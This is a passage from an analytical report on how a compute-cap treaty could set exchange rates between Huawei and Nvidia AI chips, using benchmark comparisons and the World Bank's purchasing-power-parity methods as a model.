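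The system guesses one extra token per step, and these results also depend on the researchers' assumption that 70% of the guesses would be right. A step then yields 1.7 tokens on average. If only half the guesses were right, a step would yield 1.5 tokens, and the speed would fall from 1,943 tokens per second to about 1,710.

The 910C has no FP8 hardware, so the researchers converted the model to INT8 and checked its accuracy against DeepSeek's own online service on 16 tests of knowledge, programming, mathematics and Chinese. They ran the two mathematics competitions 32 times each to reduce the influence of chance. The INT8 version scored lower on 11 tests and higher on five, and its largest drop was 0.7 percentage points. A treaty could reasonably accept a conversion that passes such a check, though inspectors would want to choose the tests themselves.

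### Three ways to compare the 910C with Nvidia's chips

Zuo and colleagues did not test any Nvidia chips on the whole task. They compared their results with published figures for the H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. The H100 figures come from SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The H800 figures come from DeepSeek, with one set from its live service and another from a performance profile (a recorded test run).

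The table uses the 910C's results of 5,655 tokens per second in prefill and 1,943 in decode:

| Nvidia chip and source | Stage | Nvidia's tokens per second per chip | Worth of one 910C, per chip | Worth of one 910C, per unit of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SGLang | Prefill | 6,288 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| H800, live service | Prefill | 4,026 | 1.40 | 1.85 |
| H800, profile | Prefill | 7,839 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
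| H100, SGLang | Decode | 2,172 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| H800, live service | Decode | 1,850 | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| H800, profile | Decode | 2,325 | 0.84 | 1.10 |

One 910C is worth about 0.9 of an H100 in both stages. If one state held 100,000 H100s, its rival could hold about 112,000 910Cs.

The 910C scores higher than the H100 on the paper's own measure, throughput per unit of peak performance. The researchers divided each throughput by the chip's peak 8-bit speed, which is about 1,500 TFLOP/s for the 910C and 1,980 for the H100. This ratio measures how well the software uses the arithmetic units. It can't serve as an exchange rate, because a slow chip that is always busy would score higher than a fast one that is sometimes idle.

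The measure also suits decode poorly, because decode depends mainly on memory. According to figures from Phillips-Robins and Tan, the 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak performance but about 95% of its memory bandwidth. If both chips used their full bandwidth and nothing else mattered, the 910C would score about 1.25 on this measure despite producing fewer tokens than the H100.

The 910C probably produces fewer tokens per watt than the H100. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* puts the power needed for 42 CloudMatrix384 systems at about 23 megawatts, or 1.43 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 per chip. On these figures, a 910C produces about 0.8 times as many tokens per watt as an H100. The estimate is rough because neither power figure comes from the tests and Nvidia's excludes the network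 between servers.

IFP expected Huawei's software to make the gap with Nvidia wider than peak ratings suggest, but these short tests found a narrower gap, with a measured rate of 0.9 against a peak ratio of 0.76. Under a cap, China would be allowed about 132,000 910Cs if they were counted by peak performance and 112,000 if they were counted by these tests, so its negotiators would do better to ask for peak performance.

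### Which choices raise the 910C's rating

Most of the paper's choices raise the 910C's rating, which would count against China under a cap.

Which Nvidia chip is used for comparison matters most. Nvidia was already selling its newer Blackwell chips when the paper appeared. Tech Buzz China estimates that, in 16-bit formats, about 16,000 910Cs equal 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips, so one 910C is worth roughly a third of a Blackwell.

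Differences in the software run on the Nvidia chips account for the wide range in the table. The H100 and H800 have the same peak performance, yet in DeepSeek's profile the H800 processed 25% more tokens in prefill than the H100 did with SGLang. With DeepSeek's software, an H100 would probably do at least as well as the H800, and one 910C would then be worth at most 0.72 H100s.

The live-service figures are the least suitable for an exchange rate, because a service has quiet periods and requests of many lengths. They also depend on whether the operator counts input tokens found in the cache. DeepSeek's H800s each processed 9,213 input tokens per second with those tokens included and 4,026 without them. One 910C would be worth 0.61 H800s by the first count and 1.40 by the second.

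Precision affects the rating because the H100 can run DeepSeek's FP8 models directly and the 910C can't. If a treaty accepted only floating-point formats, the 910C would have to use 16 bits, which would roughly halve its prefill speed and lower its rating to about 0.45 H100s. American negotiators would gain from accepting INT8, since that raises the 910C's rating.

**The size of the linked cluster** also helps the 910C. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* attributes Huawei's engineering advantage more to the whole system than to the chip. When 256 processors combined the results of their experts, the step took 149 microseconds on Huawei's network and 360 on the H800's. A test limited to one server of eight chips would remove this advantage, but it would also exclude the H100, because the model needs about 671 GB in an 8-bit format and eight H100s have 640 GB of memory.

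The decode comparison slightly favours Nvidia because the H100 result was measured at a higher latency. The H100 took about 55.6 milliseconds per token and the 910C 49.4. To meet a strict limit of 50 milliseconds, the H100 would have needed a smaller batch, which would have lowered its throughput.

Request length has a smaller effect. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that, with 2,000-token inputs, each server of eight H100s produced 22,300 output tokens per second, or about 2,790 per chip. Compared with Huawei's result for similar prompts, this makes one 910C worth 0.85 H100s, if users waited about equally long for each token in both tests.

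Comparing results from different settings would distort the rate far more than any of these choices. If Huawei submitted its result for the 15-millisecond limit and inspectors compared it with the H100's result at 55.6 milliseconds, one 910C would appear to be worth only 0.25 H100s. China could then hold 400,000 910Cs against 100,000 H100s.

### The 60% estimate

A lower but better-known estimate, which press reports in early 2025 attributed to DeepSeek's researchers, is that the 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's inference performance. The estimate circulated without a stated model, batch size, request length or latency limit, and nobody appears to have published the test behind it.

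If a 910C counts as 60% of an H100, China could hold 167,000 910Cs against 100,000 H100s, about 55,000 more than under the CloudMatrix384 results. Early software, a 16-bit format or a small group of chips could each explain the lower 60% estimate. Without the test settings, negotiators can't tell which explanation applies, so the estimate is too vague to use in a treaty.

### SemiAnalysis on DeepSeek V4

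Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, supports FP8 and comes in two versions, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. Chow and Chen write in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that both could run DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release in April 2026.

*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports the first six weeks of tests with SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark. It plots throughput against speed per user for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. For Huawei's 950DT it gives only an execution trace, a record of which operations the chip performed and when. The trace covers three decode steps of V4 Flash, the smaller version of the model, spread across 16 processors. It shows that Huawei's software does much of its communication and calculation at the same time, but it gives no exchange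 rate. SemiAnalysis said it had throughput figures for Huawei and would later publish a comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200, using the same test program for all three.

Results for other chips show how quickly such a comparison could go out of date. At 50 tokens per second per user, the B200's throughput per megawatt rose from 300,000 tokens per second to nearly 500,000 in six weeks on unchanged hardware. A Huawei result from release day would have equaled about 40% fewer B200s by the end of that period. AMD's MI355X improved more than a hundredfold in its first month, though it had started at only one or two tokens per second per user.

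Shan and colleagues also found a case in which measuring speed without checking accuracy would have been meaningless. Nvidia's engineers had removed an error message from the company's serving software without fixing the cause. For over a week the software ran V4 Pro, the larger version, without crashing but produced invalid text.

To account for guessed tokens, Huawei publishes the time for each decode step, and users multiply the steps per second by the number of tokens their own text yields per step. Two states could measure the step time on each chip and write the number of tokens per step into the treaty, so that neither could influence the result by choosing text that is easy or hard to predict.

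In a follow-up, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) ran small hardware tests on one version of the 950PR. They found that "950" covers many variants with different core counts, cache sizes and amounts of memory. Huawei sorts its chips by quality and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. This may explain why published peaks differ. Epoch AI lists 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 for the 950PR, while an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, gives 1,560 for the 950DT. A treaty would need a rate for each variant, because otherwise a chip owner could submit the weakest one for testing and install the strongest.

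### DeepSeek's own comparison

The best comparison so far comes from DeepSeek, which serves its models on both companies' chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's 950DT. DeepSeek's published charts show the 950DT and Nvidia's B200 under identical settings: 64 chips sharing the experts, a context of about 130,000 tokens, and three guessed tokens per step with an acceptance rate of 75%.

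钛媒体 read the throughputs off the charts, so they are approximate. The last two columns follow from dividing them by the number of requests:

| Requests per chip | 950DT (tokens per second) | B200 (tokens per second) | Worth of one 950DT, in B200s | 950DT, speed per user | B200, speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 0.93 | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 0.84 | 294 | 350 |
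| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 0.65 | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 0.47 | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 0.38 | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 0.36 | 39 | 108 |

The article concludes that nobody can say how far Huawei is behind without stating the number of simultaneous requests. That is true if both chips must handle the same number. With eight requests, however, the B200 has much unused capacity, and its operator could add users until the speed each one gets falls to what users get on the 950DT.

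Comparing the chips at equal speed per user removes nearly all the variation in their throughput ratio. At 125 tokens per second per user, the 950DT delivers about 8,500 tokens per second in total and the B200 about 26,800, a ratio of 0.32. The ratio is 0.31 at 200 tokens per second per user and 0.30 at 300. These figures are linearly interpolated between measured points. Against 100,000 B200s, a rule that fixed the batch at eight would allow 107,000 950DTs, while a rule that fixed the speed per user would allow between 315,000 and 335,000. China would therefore argue for fixing the speed per user, and the United States for fixing a small batch.

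In prefill, one 950DT is worth about 0.37 B200s, and the ratio hardly changes when the batch grows from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens per chip. This is about twice the ratio of their peak FP8 speeds, 0.18 (804 against 4,500 TFLOP/s). 钛媒体 infers that the B200 isn't working at full capacity. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that DeepSeek's attention code reaches 98.5% of the Ascend's available arithmetic speed in prefill, so that code can hardly get faster on the Ascend. Better code for the B200 would lower the 950DT's value relative to the B200 and so raise China's allowance.

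DeepSeek has a stake in its own test results, since it can't buy all the Nvidia chips it wants and benefits if Huawei's look like a good substitute. According to Shan and colleagues, it also designed V4 partly for Ascend chips. Its software is public, so others can check the results, but 钛媒体 notes that DeepSeek withheld one piece of hand-tuned code. Without it, the public version is up to 5% slower. Under a cap, 5% would amount to thousands of chips, and outsiders know about the omission only because DeepSeek disclosed it.

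DeepSeek also published revenue figures for the chips. At 80% load and off-peak prices, a 950DT brings in 117.9 yuan per hour, which is 0.37 times the 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competitor that 赵 believes to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Revenue works like a basket of prefill and decode in which DeepSeek's customers determine the amounts and its price list determines the weights. Two states could hardly adopt this ratio as an exchange rate as it stands, because DeepSeek could change it by changing its prices.

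In the live service, measured throughput also depends heavily on whether cached tokens are counted. The average request has about 98,000 input tokens, and 97.2% of them are already in the cache. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the 950DT's prefill throughput as 26,030 tokens per second without the cached tokens and 929,600 with them. If one side counted cached tokens and the other did not, the exchange rate would be wrong by a factor of about 36.

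Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave investors a simpler estimate of four Ascend chips to one Blackwell, according to Tech Buzz China. The article's own estimate for the 950 series is close to that, at 4.5 to 5.1 chips per Blackwell, based on peak 16-bit performance. By the same measure, three of the older 910Cs equal one Blackwell, so a 910C counts for more than a 950. The 950's main improvement in arithmetic is in shorter number formats, which a 16-bit rating does not measure.

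All the measured results are for inference. A treaty aimed at training would need other tests. 赵 reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next large model on a future Ascend chip.

### The ratios and their settings

| Chips compared | Measure and settings | Worth of one Huawei chip |
|---|---|---|
| 910C and H100 | Peak performance, 8-bit | 0.76 |
| 910C and H100 | Prefill, 4,096-token prompts, INT8 on the 910C, SGLang on the H100 | 0.90 |
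| 910C and H100 | The same, per unit of peak performance | 1.18 |
| 910C and H100 | Decode, about 4,000 tokens, 96 and 128 requests per chip, 49 and 56 ms per token | 0.89 |
| 910C and H100 | The same, per watt of rated power | about 0.8 |
| 910C and H800 | Prefill, DeepSeek's live service, cached tokens left out | 1.40 |
| 910C and H800 | Prefill, 4,096-token prompts, DeepSeek's profile | 0.72 |
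| 910C and H100 | Inference, settings unknown (the 60% estimate) | 0.6 |
| 950DT and B200 | Peak performance, FP8 | 0.18 |
| 950DT and B200 | Prefill, 8,192 to 32,768 tokens per chip | 0.37 |
| 950DT and B200 | Decode, 130,000-token context, 8 requests per chip | 0.93 |
| 950DT and B200 | Decode, 130,000-token context, 256 requests per chip | 0.36 |
| 950DT and B200 | Decode, 130,000-token context, equal speed of 125 to 300 tokens per second per user | 0.30 to 0.32 |
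| 950DT and probably B200 or GB200 | Revenue per hour, V4.1 Flash, 950DT at 80% load | 0.37 |
| Ascend and Blackwell | Liang's estimate, settings unknown | 0.25 |

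## Purchasing power parities and the choice of a common basket

To compare two economies, economists have to convert one country's output into the other's currency. The market exchange rate is unsuitable for this because it can jump suddenly and because rents, haircuts and other things not traded across borders usually cost less in poorer countries. Economists therefore use purchasing power parities (PPPs), conversion rates that reflect what the same goods cost in each country. In an example from the World Bank's *Purchasing Power Parities and the Real Size of World Economies* (2015), a hamburger costs 4.80 euros in France and 4 dollars in the United States, so the PPP for hamburgers is 1.20 euros per dollar.

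A PPP for a whole economy requires a basket of goods, just as an exchange rate between chips requires a basket of workloads. The International Comparison Program (ICP) draws up that basket. It began in the late 1960s as a research project of the United Nations and the University of Pennsylvania. The World Bank now hosts its global office, and 199 economies took part in the 2011 round. China's National Bureau of Statistics and the US Office of Management and Budget had seats on the executive board for that round. According to the United Nations, the program's basic principle is that all participants agree on the method, work plan and timetable.

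The measured size of China's economy depends heavily on the conversion rate. In 2011 it was 47% as large as the US economy at the market rate of 6.46 yuan per dollar, and 87% as large at the PPP of 3.51.

### How the program chooses its items

The ICP divides spending into 155 groups, such as rice and garments. Nobody has a complete list of what people buy, so statisticians choose the items in each group by judgement. The World Bank recommends 10 to 15 kinds of rice but 70 to 100 garments, because garments vary much more. By the same reasoning, a basket of AI workloads would need few tests of prefill and more of decode, because the prefill ratio between Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B200 hardly changed with batch size.

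Each item has a written description of the features that affect its price, sometimes including the brand. Countries mostly price the items on a regional list. China belongs to the Asia and Pacific region, and the United States to a group run by the OECD and the EU's statistical office. To link the regions, the global office drew up a list of 618 household goods and services in consultation with regional and national statisticians. The Asia and Pacific region priced 412 of them and the United States' group priced 394, so both priced at least 188 of the same items.

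### Comparable goods and typical goods

Some goods are the same everywhere but typical of only a few countries, while others are typical of one country and hard to find elsewhere. The World Bank puts comparability first because comparing different goods is meaningless, whereas comparing untypical goods only biases the result. Goods that few people buy tend to be relatively expensive, so a country that can price mostly untypical goods appears more expensive than it is, which makes its economy look too small.

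To reduce this bias, the ICP has countries price one another's typical goods as well as their own. In most regions, countries also mark each household item as important or less important, and important items get three times the weight of the others in their group.

AI workloads present the same conflict. A chip will probably run an unfamiliar model slowly, because its engineers haven't tuned their software for that model, and a state under a cap would welcome a test that makes its chips look slow. Giving typical workloads more weight would help, provided the states didn't decide for themselves which workloads were typical. The World Bank concedes that marking items as important is subjective, and a state could mark as unimportant the workloads its chips run best.

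Government services are harder to compare than household goods because they have no market price. The ICP mostly compares what governments pay for the same jobs, which assumes that civil servants are equally productive in every country. Average government pay in Hong Kong was about 100 times that in the poorest economies of the region, so without a correction those economies would have appeared to consume enormous amounts of government services. In 2011 the statisticians adjusted for productivity in several regions, using estimates of capital per worker.

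Pay measures what goes into a service, much as peak performance measures what goes into an AI computation. For education, the OECD and the EU's statistical office instead measured output by the number of students, adjusted for their scores in an international test. MLPerf also measures output, by timing how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality.

### China's objections to the 2011 results

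In the 2005 round, China supplied prices from only 11 cities, and the ICP estimated its economy at 43% the size of the US economy. For 2011 it surveyed urban and rural shops in every province, and the figure rose to 87%. Rapid growth accounts for part of the increase, but the ICP had also changed its methods, including how it linked the regions.

The National Bureau of Statistics expressed reservations about "some aspects of the methodology" and did not agree to the publication of China's headline results, but the ICP published them anyway. The World Bank's report doesn't specify which aspects the bureau meant. According to the United Nations, the board approved releasing a summary on 30 April 2014 and a full report later that year. The full report explains that the Asian Development Bank and the global office estimated China's results and that the bureau does not endorse them as official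 statistics.

Anderlini and Pilling reported in the Financial Times that China had fought for a year to undermine the data. According to an extract on the financial news site ForexLive, one person involved in preparing the report said Chinese officials had "begged and threatened for a whole year" because they worried about the political implications for relations with the United States. The Butler Eagle suggested that China wanted to avoid pressure to take on financial obligations or make concessions on trade and climate change.

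These motives are plausible, but the account of threats comes from an anonymous source. The bureau did not respond to questions from China Daily (2014), which reported that many experts considered the method flawed. A lower estimate of PPP-based output can also reduce a country's votes at the International Monetary Fund. The estimate has a weight of 20% in the formula behind the Fund's quotas, and a larger quota brings more votes as well as larger contributions.

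If the press reports are right, China wanted a low number, as a state under a cap would. It seems to have objected to the method and to publishing the result, but there is no sign that it falsified prices. The ICP could publish the result without China's consent, but a treaty could not set an exchange rate without a party's consent.

### The rounds of 2017 and 2021

China took part again in the next two rounds. The National Statistical Society of China's *Accomplishment of the International Comparison Program 2017* (2020) gives a PPP of 4.184 yuan per dollar, at which China's economy was 0.5% larger than the American one. *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021* (2024), also from the society, puts China's economy at $28.82 trillion and the American one at $23.59 trillion in 2021, a lead of 22%.

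Both times, the society stressed that the results were not official statistics. In a 2020 interview, it cited a note in which the World Bank now said the same about every participant's results. China probably found a general note easier to accept than one that singled it out.

In another interview, in 2024, the society named three technical factors that affected China's 2021 result:

- Prices in the Asia and Pacific region are generally low, which lowers China's PPP when the ICP links the regions.
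- A new method for housing in that region and a change in the linking procedure made the region's economies look larger.
- China's region compares the prices of building materials, labour and equipment hire, while the American group compares the prices of finished construction.

All three would make China's economy look too large. The third is a serious objection, because construction makes up a large share of China's output and the two methods measure different things. But a party that wants a low estimate has little reason to look for errors that make it too low, and parties negotiating over AI workloads would be just as selective.

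The World Bank warned that results from the 2011 round could be off by 15% in either direction for economies with very different structures. By that standard, the 0.5% lead in 2017 is within the margin of error, while the 22% lead in 2021 is probably real. A 15% error in a chip exchange rate would shift an allowance of 100,000 chips by about 15,000.

The ICP is also slow. The results of its last three rounds appeared about three years after the year they described. Since 2016 the program has run on a three-year cycle, and the United Nations reports that the current round covers 2024. Between rounds, economists update the PPPs using each country's inflation figures. These updates can be inaccurate. The economist Louis Kuijs calculated that the 2011 round made China's economy 15% larger than the previous estimate. An exchange rate between AI chips would be harder to update, since new software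 can change it within weeks.

### Whose use of chips sets the weights

Even when two countries agree on the items and the prices, they still have to choose the weights. People tend to buy more of what is cheap in their own country, so a basket typical of one country usually costs more in the other. Statisticians calculate the PPP between countries A and B with both baskets:

Laspeyres index = cost of A's basket at B's prices ÷ cost of A's basket at A's prices

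Paasche index = cost of B's basket at B's prices ÷ cost of B's basket at A's prices

Fisher index = √(Laspeyres index × Paasche index)

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the other two and treats both countries equally, however large their economies are.

For AI chips, the chip time a piece of work takes is used in place of a price. Suppose chip B does 0.4 times as much work as chip A in the same time in training, and 0.9 times as much in inference, which mixes prefill and decode. A's owner spends 80% of its chip time on training and 20% on inference, while B's owner does the reverse.

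In one hour, an A chip spends 0.8 hours on training and 0.2 on inference. A B chip runs training at 0.4 times A's speed and inference at 0.9 times, so it would need 0.8 ÷ 0.4 + 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 2.22 hours for the same work, which makes it worth 0.45 of an A. But a B chip spends 0.2 hours of each hour on training and 0.8 on inference. An A chip would do that work in 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80 hours, so by this measure one B is worth 0.80 of an A.

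| Weights | B hours per A hour | Worth of one B, in A chips | B chips equal to 100,000 A chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's use (Laspeyres) | 2.22 | 0.45 | 222,000 |
| B's use (Paasche) | 1.25 | 0.80 | 125,000 |
| Both (Fisher) | 1.67 | 0.60 | 167,000 |

Each chip rates lower when the weights come from the other side's use. Under a cap, B's owner would therefore argue for weights based on A's heavy use of training, while A's owner would prefer weights based on B's focus on inference. The Fisher index is a natural compromise because it gives neither side the weights it wants.

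Negotiators could instead pool the work of both sides into one basket, but the work of the side with more computing power would make up most of it. If A's owner had 100,000 chips and B's owner had 50,000, one B would be worth 0.51 of an A, and B's owner could hold 194,000 chips rather than 167,000.

The two indexes move further apart as the two sides' patterns of use diverge. The World Bank re-examined its data for any pair of economies whose indexes differed by more than a factor of two, and in the chip example they differ by a factor of 1.8. Deaton and Heston (2010), in *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts*, warn that some international comparisons are "close to impossible, even in theory". In an extreme case, B could run models but not train them. Its value measured by A's use would be zero, so the Fisher rate would also be zero and its owner could hold an unlimited number.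 A treaty would have to rate such chips only on the work they can do.

### Rates among three or more chips

With more than two countries, Fisher rates can contradict one another. Suppose a third state joins the treaty. Its chip, C, is half as fast as A at both kinds of work, and the state divides its chip time equally between them. One C is worth 0.50 of an A. Since one A is worth 1.67 B chips, one C should be worth 0.83 of a B, but a direct Fisher comparison of C with B gives 0.75. The third state could hold 200,000 chips if inspectors compared them with the first state's 100,000 A chips, and 222,000 if they compared them with the second state's 167,000 B chips.

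Rates are transitive when converting directly between two countries gives the same result as converting through any others. The ICP makes its rates transitive with the GEKS (Gini-Éltető-Köves-Szulc) method. For each pair of countries, this method takes the geometric mean of the direct Fisher rate, counted twice, and the indirect rates through each of the other countries. According to *2011 International Comparison Program in Asia and the Pacific*, the resulting rates stay close to the original Fisher rates.

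In the example, GEKS makes one B worth 0.62 of an A and one C worth 0.48 of an A, so one C is worth 0.78 of a B whether the two are compared directly or through A. The second state's allowance falls from 167,000 chips to 161,000 only because the third state has joined. To prevent this, the first two states could fix the rate between their own chips and set later members' rates without changing it. The ICP has a similar rule, which keeps the relative sizes of two economies in the same region unchanged when it adds the rest of the world.

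Two states with one type of chip each would not need GEKS, but the United States and China each use several types and could run into the same contradictions among those types.

### Prices in shops and chips in laboratories

The analogy with PPPs fails when it comes to measurement. Price collectors record what shops charge, and shopkeepers set those prices for their customers without considering the ICP. For the 2017 round, China's statistical society collected prices from about 40,000 outlets. A government could still falsify the data afterwards, but many people can see the prices and would notice a large discrepancy.

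The owner of an AI chip, by contrast, controls how fast it runs in a test and can under-report its speed, which is not on public display as shop prices are. If B's owner used poor software that cut B's inference result from 0.9 to 0.6, the Fisher rate would fall from 0.60 to 0.49 and the allowance would rise from 167,000 chips to 204,000.

The weights are also easier to manipulate than the ICP's, which come from national accounts that governments compile for many other purposes. AI laboratories rarely disclose how they divide their chip time. If B's owner claimed to spend 50% of its chip time on training instead of the true 20%, it could hold 185,000 chips. If only A's owner exaggerated, claiming 50% inference instead of 20%, B's owner could hold just 150,000. Inspectors would need access to usage records, or the parties would have to agree on the weights in the treaty.

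The ICP's error checks would catch some under-reporting. Statisticians convert all the prices for an item into one currency and query any outside 80% to 125% of the average. When they convert with PPPs calculated from the same prices, a country that overstated every price by 30% would pass, because its PPP would rise by 30% too. Likewise, a chip that ran every test 30% too slowly would show no unusual result. In the early rounds, however, the statisticians also convert with market exchange rates, which don't depend on the submitted prices. Peak performance and memory bandwidth could serve the same purpose for chips.

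## How the cases compare, and how two rivals could set the workloads

The eight cases differ in who chose the work, what the rules left open and who ran the tests.

| Case | Who chose the workload | Fixed and free | How results were combined | Who ran the test | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export formulas | Officials, who used no workload | Formula fixed, nothing to tune | By the formula | Exporters calculate, and since 2026 US laboratories check chips bound for China | New formulas in 1991, 2006 and 2022 |
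| LINPACK | TOP500 organisers | Equations, method and precision fixed; problem size and code free | Only one workload | The owner | Same test since 1993 |
| SPEC CPU | Competing manufacturers | Programs and inputs fixed; compiler settings free within limits | Geometric mean | The owner | Latest suite after nine years |
| MLPerf Training | Members of MLCommons | Model, data and target quality fixed; batch size and precision free within limits | Not combined | The owner, with rivals as reviewers | Up to two new tests per round |
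| MLPerf Inference, Endpoints and InferenceX | Members of MLCommons; SemiAnalysis | Models and requests fixed; batch size and parallelism free | Not combined | The owner; SemiAnalysis for InferenceX | Twice a year or continuously |
| Chinese server standard | A group led by Huawei, with Intel and AMD | Nine types of task fixed; models open | No agreed basket | A separate tester | About three years from industry to national standard |
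| DeepSeek models on Huawei and Nvidia chips | Huawei, then DeepSeek | Model fixed; settings identical only in DeepSeek's comparison | Not combined | The chipmaker or a major user | With each new model |
| Purchasing power parities | The program's global office and national statisticians | Descriptions of goods fixed; countries price what they can find | Fisher indexes, made transitive | National statistical offices | Every three years |

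The participants' motives explain most of the differences between the rules. Supercomputing centres and chipmakers want high scores, so the rules for LINPACK, SPEC and MLPerf can leave tuning to the owner and deal mainly with exaggerated scores. Exporters want low ratings, so export officials use a formula that counts a chip's fastest mode. China apparently wanted a low result from the 2011 price comparison, but many people could see the shop prices behind it. None of the eight cases combines a measured workload with owners who gain from a slow result, as a cap based on delivered throughput would.

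Owners usually test their own machines. The Chinese server standard and InferenceX are exceptions, and a treaty would do better to follow them. Rival states have accepted common measurements mainly when the results had no automatic consequences. China could stay off the TOP500 list for years and refuse to endorse its price data, but a party to a treaty would have to accept the result.

### What each choice does to the rate

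The invented chips A and B from the roofline example show which way each choice of workload moves the exchange rate. A has two and a half times B's arithmetic speed, and B has 20% more memory bandwidth. A's owner wants a high rating for B, and B's owner wants a low one.

| Choice | Raises B's rating | Lowers B's rating | Most relevant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixture of experts | Dense model | MLPerf's test with DeepSeek-V3 |
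| Sequence length | Long conversations | Short requests | AgentX |
| Batch size | Small | Large | DeepSeek's comparison of the 950DT and B200 |
| Parallelism | Group size that suits B's network | Group size that suits A's network | CloudMatrix384 |
| Precision | Formats that both chips support | Formats that only A supports | FP4 in MLPerf Training |
| Latency limit | Tight | None | MLPerf Endpoints |
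| Weights | Mostly decode | Mostly training and prefill | Purchasing power parities |

The two sides could probably agree to use open-weight models, since American companies already test their chips with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. Under a cap, however, a chip that runs the chosen model well would count for more against its owner's limit. DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Huawei's chips, so Chinese negotiators would do better to propose an American model that Huawei's engineers have never tuned, while American negotiators would propose DeepSeek's. One model from each country would be a fair compromise if both sides had several months to prepare their software.

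The rivals could fix the sequence lengths or take them from recordings of real sessions. Recordings are more realistic, but each side could choose the sessions that suit it, so fixed lengths are safer. The treaty would also have to exclude tokens already in a system's cache, because counting them can inflate a prefill figure many times over.

DeepSeek's comparison showed that no single batch size is fair to both chips, and an owner allowed to choose the size would deliberately choose one that lowered its chip's throughput. Testers could instead try a long list of sizes on each chip and count the highest throughput achieved within the latency limit.

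They could search for the best parallelism settings in the same way, but the treaty would have to state the number of chips. It should also count tokens or training time rather than operations, because chips often save memory during training by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that needs 10^25 operations in theory but takes 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. Counting operations would then overstate the useful work by 50%.

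The parties could require one common number format or accept any format that passes an accuracy check. Requiring a 16-bit format would leave out the shorter formats in which newer chips are fastest. An accuracy check is better, provided the testers, not the chip's owner, choose the format.

Both chips have to be able to meet a latency limit comfortably. If one can barely meet it, the ratio becomes extreme, as when one Vera Rubin was rated as equal to 28 GB300s. Reinforcement learning needs no latency limit because no user is waiting.

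The treaty should state the weights as numbers instead of relying on usage records, and it should keep each weight small. Under a weighted geometric mean, an owner who halves its chip's speed on one workload multiplies its allowance by 2^w, where w is that workload's weight. If the weight is 40%, the owner is allowed 32% more chips, but if it is 10%, the owner is allowed only 7% more.

### Consensus, nominations and lots

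Suppose every candidate workload is either compute-bound, which makes one B chip worth 0.4 A chips, or memory-bound, which makes it worth 1.2. The treaty sets the exchange rate at the geometric mean across the reference workloads, and one state holds 100,000 A chips.

A joint committee that decides by consensus would probably agree on very little once the treaty was in force. Raising B's rating would leave B's owner with fewer chips, and lowering it would leave B's owner with more, so one side would always have a reason to refuse. The rate would therefore stay where the fallback rule put it. If the fallback is a peak rating, B's owner already has its best result, 250,000 chips, and can veto every test. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could have this problem, since it assigns decisions to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China.

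SPEC's committee avoids deadlock partly because its members often don't know how fast a program will run on a competitor's next machine. Two states could recreate some of that uncertainty by choosing the workloads for each generation of chips before either state has built those chips.

If each side nominated the same number of workloads, the two would at least arrive at an exchange rate. Each would look for tasks that its own chips do badly, so B's owner would nominate only compute-bound workloads and A's owner only memory-bound ones. One B would then be worth 0.69 of an A, and B's owner could hold 144,000 of them, however many workloads each side nominated. But the basket might contain little of the work that either side does.

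This method fails if one side finds a more extreme workload than the other. At a minimum speed of 150 tokens per second per user, one B was worth 2.6 A chips. If A's owner nominated only tests of that kind, B's rating would rise to 1.02 and the allowance would fall to 98,000. Letting each side strike out a few of the other's nominations would not help, because the other side would submit several equally extreme ones. A better safeguard would be to reject any test whose measured ratio lies far outside the range between the ratio of the chips' peaks and the ratio of their bandwidths.

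A draw by lot moves the dispute to the pool. If the parties agree on 20 compute-bound and 20 memory-bound workloads and draw six, the most likely result is three of each, but this happens in only about a third of draws:

| Memory-bound workloads drawn | Probability | Worth of one B, in A chips | B chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9% | 0.40 or 0.48 | 250,000 or 208,000 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.58 | 173,000 |
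| 3 | 34% | 0.69 | 144,000 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.83 | 120,000 |
| 5 or 6 | 9% | 1.00 or 1.20 | 100,000 or 83,000 |

Few governments would risk tens of thousands of chips on a random draw. Drawing three workloads from each group would remove the risk in this example, so random selection is better suited to details than to categories. MLPerf already uses it for details. About a week before the deadline for inference results, the working group's chair hands out random seeds for the program that generates the requests.

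The parties should draw the workloads several months before testing. In a sales contest, a late draw stops companies from preparing tricks for a particular test, but under a cap it would give the owner a plausible excuse for slow software.

A combination would probably hold up best. The treaty would fix the categories and weights, each side would nominate an equal number of models, and a random draw would settle the exact prompts and request lengths.

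### Making slow results unprofitable

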